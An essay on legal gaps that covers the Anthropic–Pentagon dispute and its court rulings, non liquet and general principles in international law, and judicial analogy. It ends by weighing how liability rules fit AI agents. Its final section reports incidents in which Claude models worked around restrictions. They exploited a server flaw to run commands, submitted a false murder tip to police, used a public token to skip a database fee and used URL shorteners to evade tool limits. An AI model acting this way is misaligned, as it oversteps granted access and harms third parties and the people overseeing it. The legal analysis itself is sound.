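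Amodei refused on 26 February in the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the Department could choose another contractor and offered to help with the transition. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

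### Why the government objected to a supplier's limits

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a contract term barring a lawful use is in effect a rule for the government written by a company. He reasoned that voters choose the officials who run the armed forces and Congress can forbid uses it dislikes, but nobody elects a software supplier, and the government may have no alternative if only a few companies can build the technology. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thought Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

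The Department also had practical complaints. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. "Mass surveillance" is also a vague term, and a commander would not want to argue about its meaning with a supplier's lawyers during an operation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios that the Department's existing policies on AI and autonomous weapons were enough to avoid a regulatory vacuum.

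Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a Claude model once the Department had installed it, which weakens the practical complaint. The government eventually stopped arguing that it could. The remaining worry was that the company might secretly tamper with a later version, although the Department tests each model before using it.

The democratic argument is harder to answer, but it depends on someone with democratic authority having considered the question. The claim that "the law sets the limits" describes a decision by elected legislators only where Congress has prohibited or authorised the practice. If Congress has never considered it, officials set the limits themselves, and the phrase "all lawful uses" lets them treat the absence of a prohibition as congressional approval. Department policies do not solve this, because the Department can rewrite them.

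### Why Anthropic wanted limits beyond the law

Anthropic argued that some surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. It gave the example of purchased records, which AI can combine into a profile of anyone. Under an "all lawful uses" term, Anthropic would have supplied the AI for this. In refusing, the company relied on the default that a private person may do what the law doesn't forbid, since no law obliged it to sell its product for a use it objected to. The Defense Production Act might have done so, but Hegseth only threatened to invoke it.

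The argument on autonomous weapons did not depend on a gap in the law. Amodei said that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, but he did not rule out such weapons for the future. Even people who think a manufacturer should have no say in policy should give some weight to its opinion that its product is unfit for a purpose. Amodei made a similar point about surveillance in his emails, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

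Law professor Michael Dorf thinks mass surveillance is already unlawful, and that using autonomous weapons under current conditions would probably violate international law because of the danger to civilians (*Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, Dorf on Law). If so, an "any lawful purpose" term would exclude both, and Anthropic's exceptions would add nothing. He thinks the company wanted them anyway because it rightly distrusted the Department to read the law correctly.

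Dorf and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because "mass surveillance" covers several practices. Secretly recording a whole city's phone calls would break existing law, so an exception would mainly protect against the Department misreading or ignoring it. Analysing purchased records for the same city is probably lawful on the government's reading, so the exception would change what the Department may do. In either case the Department would be the first to interpret "lawful", usually in secret, and the people under surveillance would rarely know enough to sue.

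Anthropic's position is weak mainly because its refusal could bind only Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and according to Axios that agreement does not explicitly prohibit the analysis of purchased data. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well intentioned, was a good choice to write the rules.

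### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Hegseth's determination rested on two statutes that require challenges to be filed in different courts. On 9 March Anthropic therefore filed one case in Lin's court in San Francisco and another in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that blocked the ban and the designation while the case continued. She did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. As Huddleston notes, the judge wrote that the disputes over surveillance, autonomous weapons and the extent of "all lawful uses" were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation."

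In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not fit its statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. In her view, the law was aimed at covert acts, not at a company openly insisting on a contract term.

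The difference between private and public defaults mattered in this part of the case. The agencies argued that they were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping", choosing among AI models as any customer might. Lin accepted that the Department could pick its suppliers, a freedom the Supreme Court had recognised in 1940. But she treated a government-wide ban, together with an order that other companies boycott Anthropic, as an exercise of sovereign power, which required legal authority. A federal statute forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders except "as authorized by law". The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's boycott, so Anthropic did not need to find a specific rule against boycotts.

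Lin was less strict with the president. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to order the agencies to stop using its products, because the company had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing and had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Truman had to show where his power came from, whereas Anthropic had to show that Trump lacked it. This shows how easily the burden can shift, though the difference may be justified, since only governments seize steel mills, while private companies also choose software.

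### The D.C. Circuit's decision of 25 September

The Washington case, No. 26-1049, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict.

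The appeals court ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Department's systems was a security risk. Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Lin had looked at one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also held that the Department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest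 the decision.

The case turned largely on the word "manipulate". The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk by a list of acts, including sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, that ends with "or otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, read the word together with the rest of the list and the act's legislative history, and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is able and willing to enforce limits that the Department finds unreasonable.

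CCIA, a computer industry association, supported Anthropic in court, so it is hardly neutral, but the criticism seems right. A general word at the end of a list of hostile acts usually takes some of its meaning from the list. The judges were resolving the kind of vagueness Hart described, and Henderson relied more on the rule's purpose. Neither reading determines what the Department may do with purchased data.

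The two rulings contradict each other about the government's motives, but they concern different statutes, so neither cancels the other. The government's victory matters more in practice, because the exclusion under the 2018 act is enough to keep Claude out of the Department's systems.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the required notice with one sentence citing urgency. It also said that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do, and that the majority had overlooked evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's own words.

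The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that he expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not settle the original disagreement. Neither court ruled on whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased records of Americans' lives, whether a fully autonomous weapon would be lawful, or what "all lawful uses" covers. Huddleston thinks the judges were right to leave such questions to Congress, which has so far legislated on narrower points, such as human control over nuclear launch decisions.

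The September decision affects those questions indirectly. If a supplier's restrictions can count as a security risk whatever its motives, a company that uses contract terms to fill a gap in the law may lose its defence business. Suppliers that need the business will probably accept "all lawful uses", and the only limits on military use of their AI will then be those Congress has already set.

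## The view that courts must always find an answer

The judges in the Anthropic cases could leave open whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased records, because they could decide who won without answering that question. But when a case depends on a point that the law leaves open, judges in most countries must still give judgment, and some international lawyers think the same duty binds the judges of the world court.

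### Lauterpacht's argument and his evidence

The best-known defender of courts' duty to find an answer is Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor who sat on the International Court of Justice from 1955 until his death in 1960. He argued for it in a 1927 book on private-law analogies, in *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933), and in a 1958 essay. Wang reconstructs the reasoning in *The Origins and Operation of the General Principles of Law*.

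Lauterpacht admitted that international law in the 1920s had many gaps. But he thought completeness was an assumption behind every legal system, not something a lawyer could check by counting rules. People take disputes to court to avoid settling them by force, and a court that could send them away without a decision would defeat that purpose.

Lauterpacht also found a legal source for the duty. National courts everywhere have to decide the cases before them, so the ban on *non liquet* is itself a general principle of law, and Article 38 makes such principles binding on the world court. Article 38 also lets the judges draw on the legal experience of all nations, including private law, to reach a decision. He concluded that general principles had removed "the last vestige of the possibility of gaps", meaning deadlocks that prevent a judgment.

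Lauterpacht's view answers Navarro's objection that a judge's duty has to come from some legal source. It also leads to different results from Kelsen's view that a court can always dismiss a claim no rule supports. Under Lauterpacht's view, the judge has to look further, among principles and analogies, and may rule against a defendant whom no specific rule condemned.

Lauterpacht's evidence was the practice of arbitrators. Morita (2017), in *The Issue of Lacunae in International Law and Non Liquet Revisited*, notes that the Institut de Droit International, a private association of leading lawyers, drafted rules in 1875 under which a tribunal could not refuse to decide because it found the facts or legal principles unclear. Lauterpacht believed that arbitrators already followed this practice uniformly before 1920. Even Julius Stone, who rejected his conclusion, found no outright *non liquet*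 in thousands of arbitrations over more than 150 years.

During the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut the telegraph cables serving Manila, and the British company that owned them wanted compensation. In a 1923 arbitration, the arbitrators reasoned that where no express rule exists, a court should work out what general principles imply and so find the solution "exactly as in the mathematical sciences". They then rejected the claim.

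That outcome shows a weakness in the evidence. A dismissal counts as a judgment, so Kelsen's theory would also predict a record without a single *non liquet*. The two views predict different outcomes only where a dismissal would settle nothing.

In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands asked the International Court of Justice which rules governed the division of the shelf between them. Morita points out that no state was a claimant or a defendant, so a refusal to answer would have favoured none of them. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted a line equidistant from the neighbouring coasts, the method in a 1958 convention. West Germany had not ratified the convention, and the court found that the method was not customary law either. It nevertheless insisted that "there are still rules and principles of law to be applied", and held that the three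 governments had to negotiate a division in accordance with equitable principles. Lauterpacht would have approved, though telling the parties to negotiate fairly comes close to admitting that the law gave no answer.

### Why the drafters of 1920 added general principles

In the summer of 1920 an Advisory Committee of Jurists met in The Hague to draft the statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice. Its members had in mind the failure of the International Prize Court, which governments had agreed in 1907 to set up for disputes over ships captured in war. Its judges were to apply "general principles of justice and equity" where no rule existed. Britain then withdrew from the declaration meant to settle the rules of prize law, and the court never opened. The committee therefore wanted judges who could always decide a case but whom governments would still trust.

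Baron Descamps of Belgium, Albert de La Pradelle of France and Francis Hagerup of Norway worried that a court confined to treaties and custom would sometimes have to declare a *non liquet*, which could amount to a denial of justice. Elihu Root, a former US Secretary of State, was more worried about giving judges too much discretion. The committee settled on "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations", which ties judges to law that already exists somewhere. According to Bjorge's *Public Law Sources and Analogies of International Law*, Lord Phillimore, the British member, later wrote that the committee had added the phrase "to meet the fears of our foreign friends".

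Phillimore gave modest examples, such as some rules of procedure, good faith, and *res judicata*, the rule that parties cannot reopen a case that a court has finally decided. The only arbitration the committee's members cited also concerned *res judicata*. The members plainly wanted to prevent a *non liquet*, but it is doubtful that they all believed, as Lauterpacht later maintained, that they were providing a rule for every possible dispute.

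Root also objected that states could choose whether to accept the court's jurisdiction, so rules that judges developed to fill gaps would burden the states that had accepted it and leave the others free. Some members, including Bernard Loder, who later dissented in the Lotus case, replied that whether a state must appear in court is a separate question from which law the court applies. Lauterpacht argued that a state accepting compulsory jurisdiction also accepts that international law is imperfect and that judges will improve it by applying general principles.

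Lauterpacht's reply is fair to a state that has knowingly accepted jurisdiction, but it does little about the imbalance that worried Root. States can also withdraw their acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction, as France did in 1974 after Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests, and as the United States did in 1985 after the court decided to hear Nicaragua's case.

In 1945, at Chile's suggestion, governments added to Article 38 that the court's "function is to decide" the disputes states submit to it. In *Shaping the Future of International Law*, the French international lawyer Alain Pellet is certain that the judges may not refuse to decide a dispute between states. Judge Rosalyn Higgins went further in her 1996 dissent, arguing that the court could not refuse to give an answer even in an advisory opinion.

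### The duty to judge in the French and Swiss codes

Lauterpacht could rely on national law because many countries have written down the duty to decide. A French statute of 1790 required judges to refer a question to the legislature when they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one, and trials stalled while they waited. Article 4 of the Civil Code of 1804 ended this by providing that a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient may be prosecuted for denial of justice. Today, a judge who persists after a warning from a superior faces a fine of 7,500 euros and a ban on holding public office for five to twenty years.

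Article 5 of the same code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. French judges therefore have to fill gaps while formally denying it, and they do this by attributing the answer to an existing article. In 1896 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, heard the case of Teffaine, a mechanic killed by a boiler explosion on a steam tug. Nobody had been careless, and the code had no rule on industrial machinery. The judges found one in half a sentence about liability for things in a person's keeping, which the drafters had probably meant only as an introduction to the rules on animals and buildings. French courts later applied the same half-sentence to cars.

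The Swiss Civil Code of 1907 is more explicit about what judges do. Under Article 1, a judge who finds no provision in the code must apply customary law and, if there is no custom either, the rule he would make as legislator. He must follow established legal scholarship and case law in doing so. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that when the lawgiver had overlooked a case, the judge should decide it as the lawgiver would have if present.

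The Swiss judge therefore needs a rule that would suit every similar case, not just a result that seems fair to the two parties in court. Swiss courts also check whether there is a gap at all. If the legislature left something out on purpose, they call this a "qualified silence" and treat it as a negative answer. This is close to the deliberate silence Judge Simma had in mind in the Kosovo case, but it is easier to establish because Swiss judges can read the parliamentary debates of a single legislature.

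### Dworkin and the right answer

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who succeeded Hart in his Oxford chair, argued from the 1970s onwards that even a hard case, one that no settled rule decides, nearly always has a right answer. In his view, the judge's job is to find that answer and there is no need to create a rule, whereas under Article 1 of the Swiss code the judge does create one.

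Dworkin's favourite example was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather in New York to stop him from changing a will that favoured Elmer. The will was valid, and the statute on wills had no exception for murderers. The court still refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin concluded that the law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or doesn't, whereas a principle has weight and can be outweighed by another. He argued that because judges treat principles as binding, the law still governs cases that no rule settles, and the parties still have rights that the judge must discover.

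To find the answer, the judge looks for the principles that best explain the statutes and precedents as a whole. An interpretation has to fit most of what legislators and courts have done, and where several fit, the judge should choose the one that gives the law its best moral justification. Dworkin imagined a judge named Hercules who had unlimited time and intelligence for this task. Real judges can only approximate his work, and they will disagree.

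The obvious objection is that excellent judges disagree after considering the same materials, so it seems odd to insist that one side was simply right. Dworkin replied that a proposition can be true even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction, and that "there is no right answer" is itself a legal conclusion that someone has to argue for. Hart answered that principles, like rules, can conflict or fail to settle a case, and that the judge then has to choose. Dworkin's reply shifts some of the burden of argument, but it doesn't show that an answer exists in any particular case.

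Dworkin conceded that the arguments on both sides might sometimes balance exactly. He thought this would be very rare in a modern legal system with many statutes and precedents, and more likely in one with few. That concession matters for international law, where a judge may have three treaties and a handful of old awards to interpret.

### How a judge reasons by analogy

*Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* (1896) is a convenient example because the New York Court of Appeals had two analogies to choose between. During the night, a thief had taken $160 from the clothes of a passenger in a locked cabin, apparently by reaching through the window. No precedent settled whether the steamboat company had to pay without proof that its staff had been careless. The judges' reasoning can be laid out in four steps.

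1. Find the rule for the nearest case. An innkeeper had to compensate guests for stolen property even without negligence. A railway company had to compensate passengers in a sleeping car only if its staff had been careless.
2. State the reason behind the rule. Hotel guests have to trust the innkeeper with their belongings while they sleep, and a strict rule removes the innkeeper's temptation to look away or to join in the theft.
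3. Test whether the reason holds in the new case. A passenger who pays for a private cabin does so for the same purposes as a hotel guest, and is just as exposed. Someone in an open berth on a train does not expect the same security.
4. Extend the rule or refuse. The court extended the innkeeper's rule to the steamboat and left the railway rule where it was.

Most of the reasoning happens in the second and third steps. A steamboat resembles a train more than a hotel in nearly every physical respect, since steamboats and trains both carry passengers, run to a timetable and burn coal. Those similarities didn't count because they had nothing to do with the reason for the innkeeper's rule.

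International tribunals use the same method but face an extra difficulty when they borrow from national law. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, sulphur dioxide from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged land across the border in the state of Washington. The arbitrators found no earlier international decision on air pollution, so they turned to US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states, which have limited sovereignty. They thought it reasonable to follow these decisions by analogy if no rule of international law contradicted them and the limits that the US Constitution places on the states' sovereignty gave no reason to reject them. They held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury.

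Applying the two conditions is the third step. Unlike countries, American states have given up the right to go to war with their neighbours and accepted a common court, so a precedent that depended on those facts would not apply between countries. However, Trail Smelter is weaker evidence for Lauterpacht's view than it looks, because Canada and the United States had agreed in advance that the arbitrators should consult American law as well as international law.

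### How a court identifies a general principle

An analogy extends one rule, whereas a general principle draws on what the rules of many legal systems have in common. Bjorge describes finding a general principle as abstraction followed by generalisation. The judge removes the local detail from a domestic rule to leave only the idea behind it, then checks that the idea can work between states.

The International Court of Justice did this in 1970, in a case about Barcelona Traction, a Canadian power company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt. Most of the shareholders were Belgian, and Belgium sued Spain on their behalf. International law had no law of companies, so, as Morita recounts, the judges consulted the rules generally accepted in national systems that recognise limited companies. Those rules treat a company as separate from its shareholders, so a wrong done to the company is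 for the company to pursue. The judges held that the claim belonged to Canada, not Belgium.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that helps to codify international law, has now written the method down in *General principles of law* (2025), a set of twelve draft conclusions. Under these, a principle derived from national law must be common to the various legal systems of the world, which requires a wide comparison that includes different regions, and it must be compatible with the international system. The draft also replaces the term "civilized nations" with "community of nations".

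The second test can rule out some principles. One of the public-law principles that Bjorge thinks international law should borrow is the requirement that a state have a positive legal basis for what it does, the rule Judge Laws applied to the county council. Applied unchanged between states, this requirement would reverse the Lotus presumption. But it rests on a government's power over its own people, and one state does not normally have such power over another. The principle fits better where an international body exercises authority over individuals.

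Lawyers disagree about how widely legal systems must share a principle for it to count as general. Bjorge thinks a study of the main legal families is enough. French law has no general doctrine of estoppel, which stops a party from going back on a position that another has relied on, so a stricter test would have prevented judges from ever recognising estoppel. Morita doubts that a principle can bind a state whose own law rejects it, since a state that consistently objects to a custom while it is forming is not bound by it. He therefore thinks Lauterpacht may have been wrong to claim that general principles will always supply a rule.

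The Commission also recognises principles formed within the international system itself, a category that several governments oppose. *Can International Law Form Its Own General Principles?* (Weinem, 2026) explains that such a principle must be "intrinsic" to the system, meaning that it appears in various sources of international law and reflects the system's basic features. It need not satisfy the test for custom. *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (Oyarzábal, 2025) acknowledges that some Commission members were concerned about the role of state consent. The concern is reasonable, because judges could use this category to bind states to rules they have neither agreed to nor practised. But when a technology is new, the category may be more useful than principles drawn from national laws, which will often cover the technology as poorly as international law does.

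Under the draft, courts mainly resort to general principles when other rules "do not address or resolve a particular issue in whole or in part". Oyarzábal explains that "address" covers cases where no rule exists, and "resolve" covers cases where a rule gives only part of the answer. He describes this provision as a statement of fact about when courts turn to general principles. The Commission therefore confirmed that general principles fill gaps, but it did not adopt Lauterpacht's claim that there is a principle for every gap or that a court must find one.

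The International Law Commission finished its work in July 2026. According to its *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*, it adopted all twelve conclusions with commentaries and recommended that the UN General Assembly take note of them and commend them to states. It did not propose a treaty, although at the same session it recommended one on the immunity of state officials. The conclusions will guide judges without binding them.

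### Why courts may not create crimes by analogy

Criminal law is the main exception. A judge may not convict someone for conduct that only resembles a crime, however closely. This follows from the principle of no punishment without law. People should be able to find out in advance what will send them to prison, and elected legislators, not judges or prosecutors, should make those rules.

German courts faced the problem in the 1890s, when people began tapping electricity without paying. The criminal code defined theft as taking a movable "thing" that belongs to someone else. The supreme court held that electricity was not a thing and that it could not extend the offence, even though the reason for punishing theft also applied to taking electricity. Parliament created a separate offence in 1900. French and Dutch judges later held that electricity could be stolen under existing law. They called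 this interpretation, which the ban on analogy permits. The difference between reading a word broadly and reasoning by analogy is small, and courts that want a conviction can sometimes avoid the ban by describing their reasoning as interpretation.

In 1935 the Nazi government changed the German criminal code so that judges could punish an act if the basic idea of a criminal statute and "healthy popular feeling" required it. The Free City of Danzig adopted similar decrees. The Permanent Court of International Justice advised that these violated the city's constitution, partly because people could no longer know beforehand whether an act was punishable. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

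The ban on using analogy against the accused does not allow a criminal court to refuse judgment, because the court can always acquit. Many systems let judges use analogy in the accused's favour, for instance to extend a defence. The ban also does not protect a defendant from a civil claim. A German who tapped a power line in 1899 could escape prison and still have to pay the electricity company. A civil claim would likewise remain possible if an AI agent did damage that no criminal statute covered.

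### When a judge fills a gap, who is making the law?

The most common objection to the duty is that it turns judges into legislators. W. Michael Reisman, an American international lawyer whom Pellet quotes, thought the world court badly suited to making law. Lawmaking is a political task that requires knowing what different groups want and how badly, and then building a coalition, and judges cannot do that while still acting as judges. The duty is also unfair to the losing party, who learns of the rule only after breaking it, unless Dworkin is right that the law already contained the answer.

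Pellet accepts that judges make law and thinks they have no choice. General international law is often vague, so a court that must decide a case has to choose between several defensible readings, and its choice shapes later law. In his view, judges may supplement existing rules but not overturn them. He gives several examples that turned out well. In 1951 the International Court of Justice abandoned the requirement that every party to a treaty accept another state's reservations (the conditions a state attaches when it joins). Four dissenting judges objected that nobody had asked the court which system would be best. The UN's law commission resisted the new approach until 1962, but states wrote it into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969.

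The other objection is that judges can choose an analogy to reach the result they want. An AI agent can be compared to an employee, a tool or an animal, and each comparison leads to a different rule of liability. A judge can also refuse every comparison. For example, if a statute makes innkeepers pay for stolen property and does not mention steamboats, a judge may extend it to steamboats because the same reason applies, or may infer that the legislature meant only innkeepers. Kelsen pointed out that no rule of logic determines which inference the judge should draw.

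Two decisions of the International Court of Justice suggest that it is hard to predict how judges will fill a gap in the law. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The convention requiring governments to warn of minefields applied only in wartime, but in 1949 the court held that Albania should have warned the ships because of "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". In 1966, in a case about South Africa's rule over South West Africa (now Namibia), the court held that humanitarian considerations may inspire rules of law but are not rules themselves. Lawyers can distinguish the two cases, but few could have predicted the second from the first.

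Defenders of the duty to decide usually first argue that refusing to decide also favors one side. If the judge declines to rule, whoever was already doing the disputed thing can continue, so a polluter would welcome a finding that the law on fumes is unclear. A judge who must decide at least has to justify the result. Stone Sweet and Andenas, in *The Law and Politics of the General Principles of Law*, treat general principles as law that judges make. They regard the justification as part of the principle, so a court that announces one without giving reasons has not really established it.

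Having to give reasons also limits which analogies judges can choose. The steamboat court had to explain the purpose of the innkeeper's rule. The company's lawyers could attack that explanation, a later court could reject it, and the state legislature could replace the rule. A judge who wants a particular result can still often reach it, but must give a reason that will also apply in the next case, where it may lead to a result the judge doesn't want.

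These safeguards work much better within a country than between countries. A judgment of the International Court of Justice formally binds only the parties, but there is no appeal, and no legislature can correct a mistake. Stone Sweet and Andenas report that some governments have responded to the growth of judge-made principles by trying to curb the courts concerned. The North Sea judgment of 1969 shows how long a correction can take. Pellet thinks the court "literally 'invented'" the requirement that states divide the seabed by equitable principles, and he calls it "most unfortunate" because nobody could predict where a line would fall. The judges fixed this problem themselves, by trial and error. By 2009, when the court divided part of the Black Sea between Romania and Ukraine, it was starting from a provisional line at equal distance from the two coasts, roughly where Denmark and the Netherlands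 had wanted to start forty years earlier.

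## Which existing rules fit an AI agent that acts on its own

A court deciding who is legally responsible for an AI agent's unexpected act will probably reason by analogy, as the New York judges did about the steamboat. Lawyers mostly compare the agent to an employee, a defective product, an animal or a tool of its user. A 2026 incident at Anthropic provides real facts for testing all four comparisons.

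### What the models did

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using URL-shortening services to escape the limits of their tool for fetching web pages.

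On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. When it reached a page about the murder, it wrote in the tip box that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

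The tip ended up in the site's spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, but the police first learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file it asked for. It used the script to copy the script's own code, spotted a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. A third model, Claude Mythos 5, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

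Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. Suppose instead that detectives had received the tip and detained a man who lived on the street it mentioned, and that he had lost his job. Suppose also that the university had shut down its server and paid specialists to inspect it. Anthropic would be the obvious defendant in both cases because it built the models, ran them and set their tasks. The four comparisons would therefore differ mainly in what the victim would have to prove. When a customer runs an agent that another company built, the choice of comparison also decides who pays.

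| The agent is like | Doctrine | Who pays | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee | Vicarious liability | The employer, even if blameless | The employee committed a civil wrong in the course of the job |
| A defective product | Product liability | The manufacturer, and often the seller | The product had a defect when it was sold, and the defect caused injury or property damage |
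| An animal | Strict liability for animals | The owner or keeper, however careful | The animal did the harm and, for a tame species, the keeper usually had to know it was dangerous |
| A tool | Negligence, or an intentional wrong | The user | The user meant the harm or failed to take reasonable care |

### The agent as an employee

Employers are liable for the wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer had forbidden the conduct. In 1862 an English omnibus company had to pay for an accident its driver caused by obstructing a rival bus, although it had given its drivers written orders not to do this. An employer avoids liability only if the employee was on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own".

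Neither the tip nor the intrusion at the university was a frolic. A model submitted the form to perform an example task, and the model at the university ran commands on the server to finish its analysis. Anthropic says most of the incidents follow this pattern, which it calls "persistence": a model that cannot complete its task works around the restriction instead of stopping. An employee who did that would nearly always be acting in the course of the job.

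The comparison with employer liability fails at an earlier step, because an employer is liable for the *employee's* wrong. Negligence requires someone who owed a duty of care, and the law treats an AI system as an object, which owes no duties. A judge could instead ask whether a human clerk who invented a sighting of a murder suspect would have committed a wrong, which would be easy to answer. But that ignores part of the reason for the rule. A human clerk can also be sued and has wages and a reputation to lose, so both the clerk and the employer have reason to be careful.

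In 2006 the American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars whose summaries of the law carry great weight in American courts, rejected the idea that a computer program can be an agent in the legal sense. Its *Restatement of Agency* describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) adds a practical doubt from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who applied the law and economics of agency to AI. Kolt conceded that agency law stops being useful where a system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble, because a principal can hardly supervise decisions it can neither follow nor interpret.

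### The agent as a defective product

The detained man could argue that Anthropic had a safer design available. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has since built tooling that blocked every described case in tests. American federal courts do not accept a later repair as proof of a defect, but if the company denies that a safer design was feasible, they may accept the repair as proof that it was.

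His larger problem is that product liability covers things a manufacturer has put on the market. Anthropic sells access to Haiku 4.5, but the copy that wrote the tip was running in Anthropic's own test. Product liability also mainly covers bodily injury and property damage. A lost salary or a bill for inspecting a server is a purely financial loss, which judges usually leave to contract law, and neither victim had a contract with Anthropic.

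The European Union has made the comparison easier for some claimants. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a university could not use it to recover its costs.

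In the United States, the leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented personalities. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her lawsuit, arguing among other things that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

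VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that chatbots "are being treated as products, not speech". That goes further than the ruling. Conway left the speech question open, and no higher court reviewed her reasoning, because Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with the company and its co-defendant, Google. Conway's distinction would also be awkward to apply in Philadelphia, where the harm would have come from the words of the tip, but the defect was the model's freedom to send them.

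### The agent as an animal

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* lists strict liability for animals among the usual ways of tracing harm done by an object back to a person. The rule fits AI agents fairly well because an animal, like an agent, acts on its own, and its keeper chose to expose the neighbours to it without being able to fully control it.

For dogs and other tame species, the victim traditionally had to show that the keeper knew of the animal's dangerous habits. On 30 July, twelve days after the tip, Anthropic publicly described three break-ins by Claude models. A court applying this rule would have to ask what the company knew on 18 July, and whether misconduct by one model is a warning about another. Copies of the same model are far more alike than any two dogs, so misconduct by one copy may be better evidence about the others than one dog's bite is about its owner's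 other dog.

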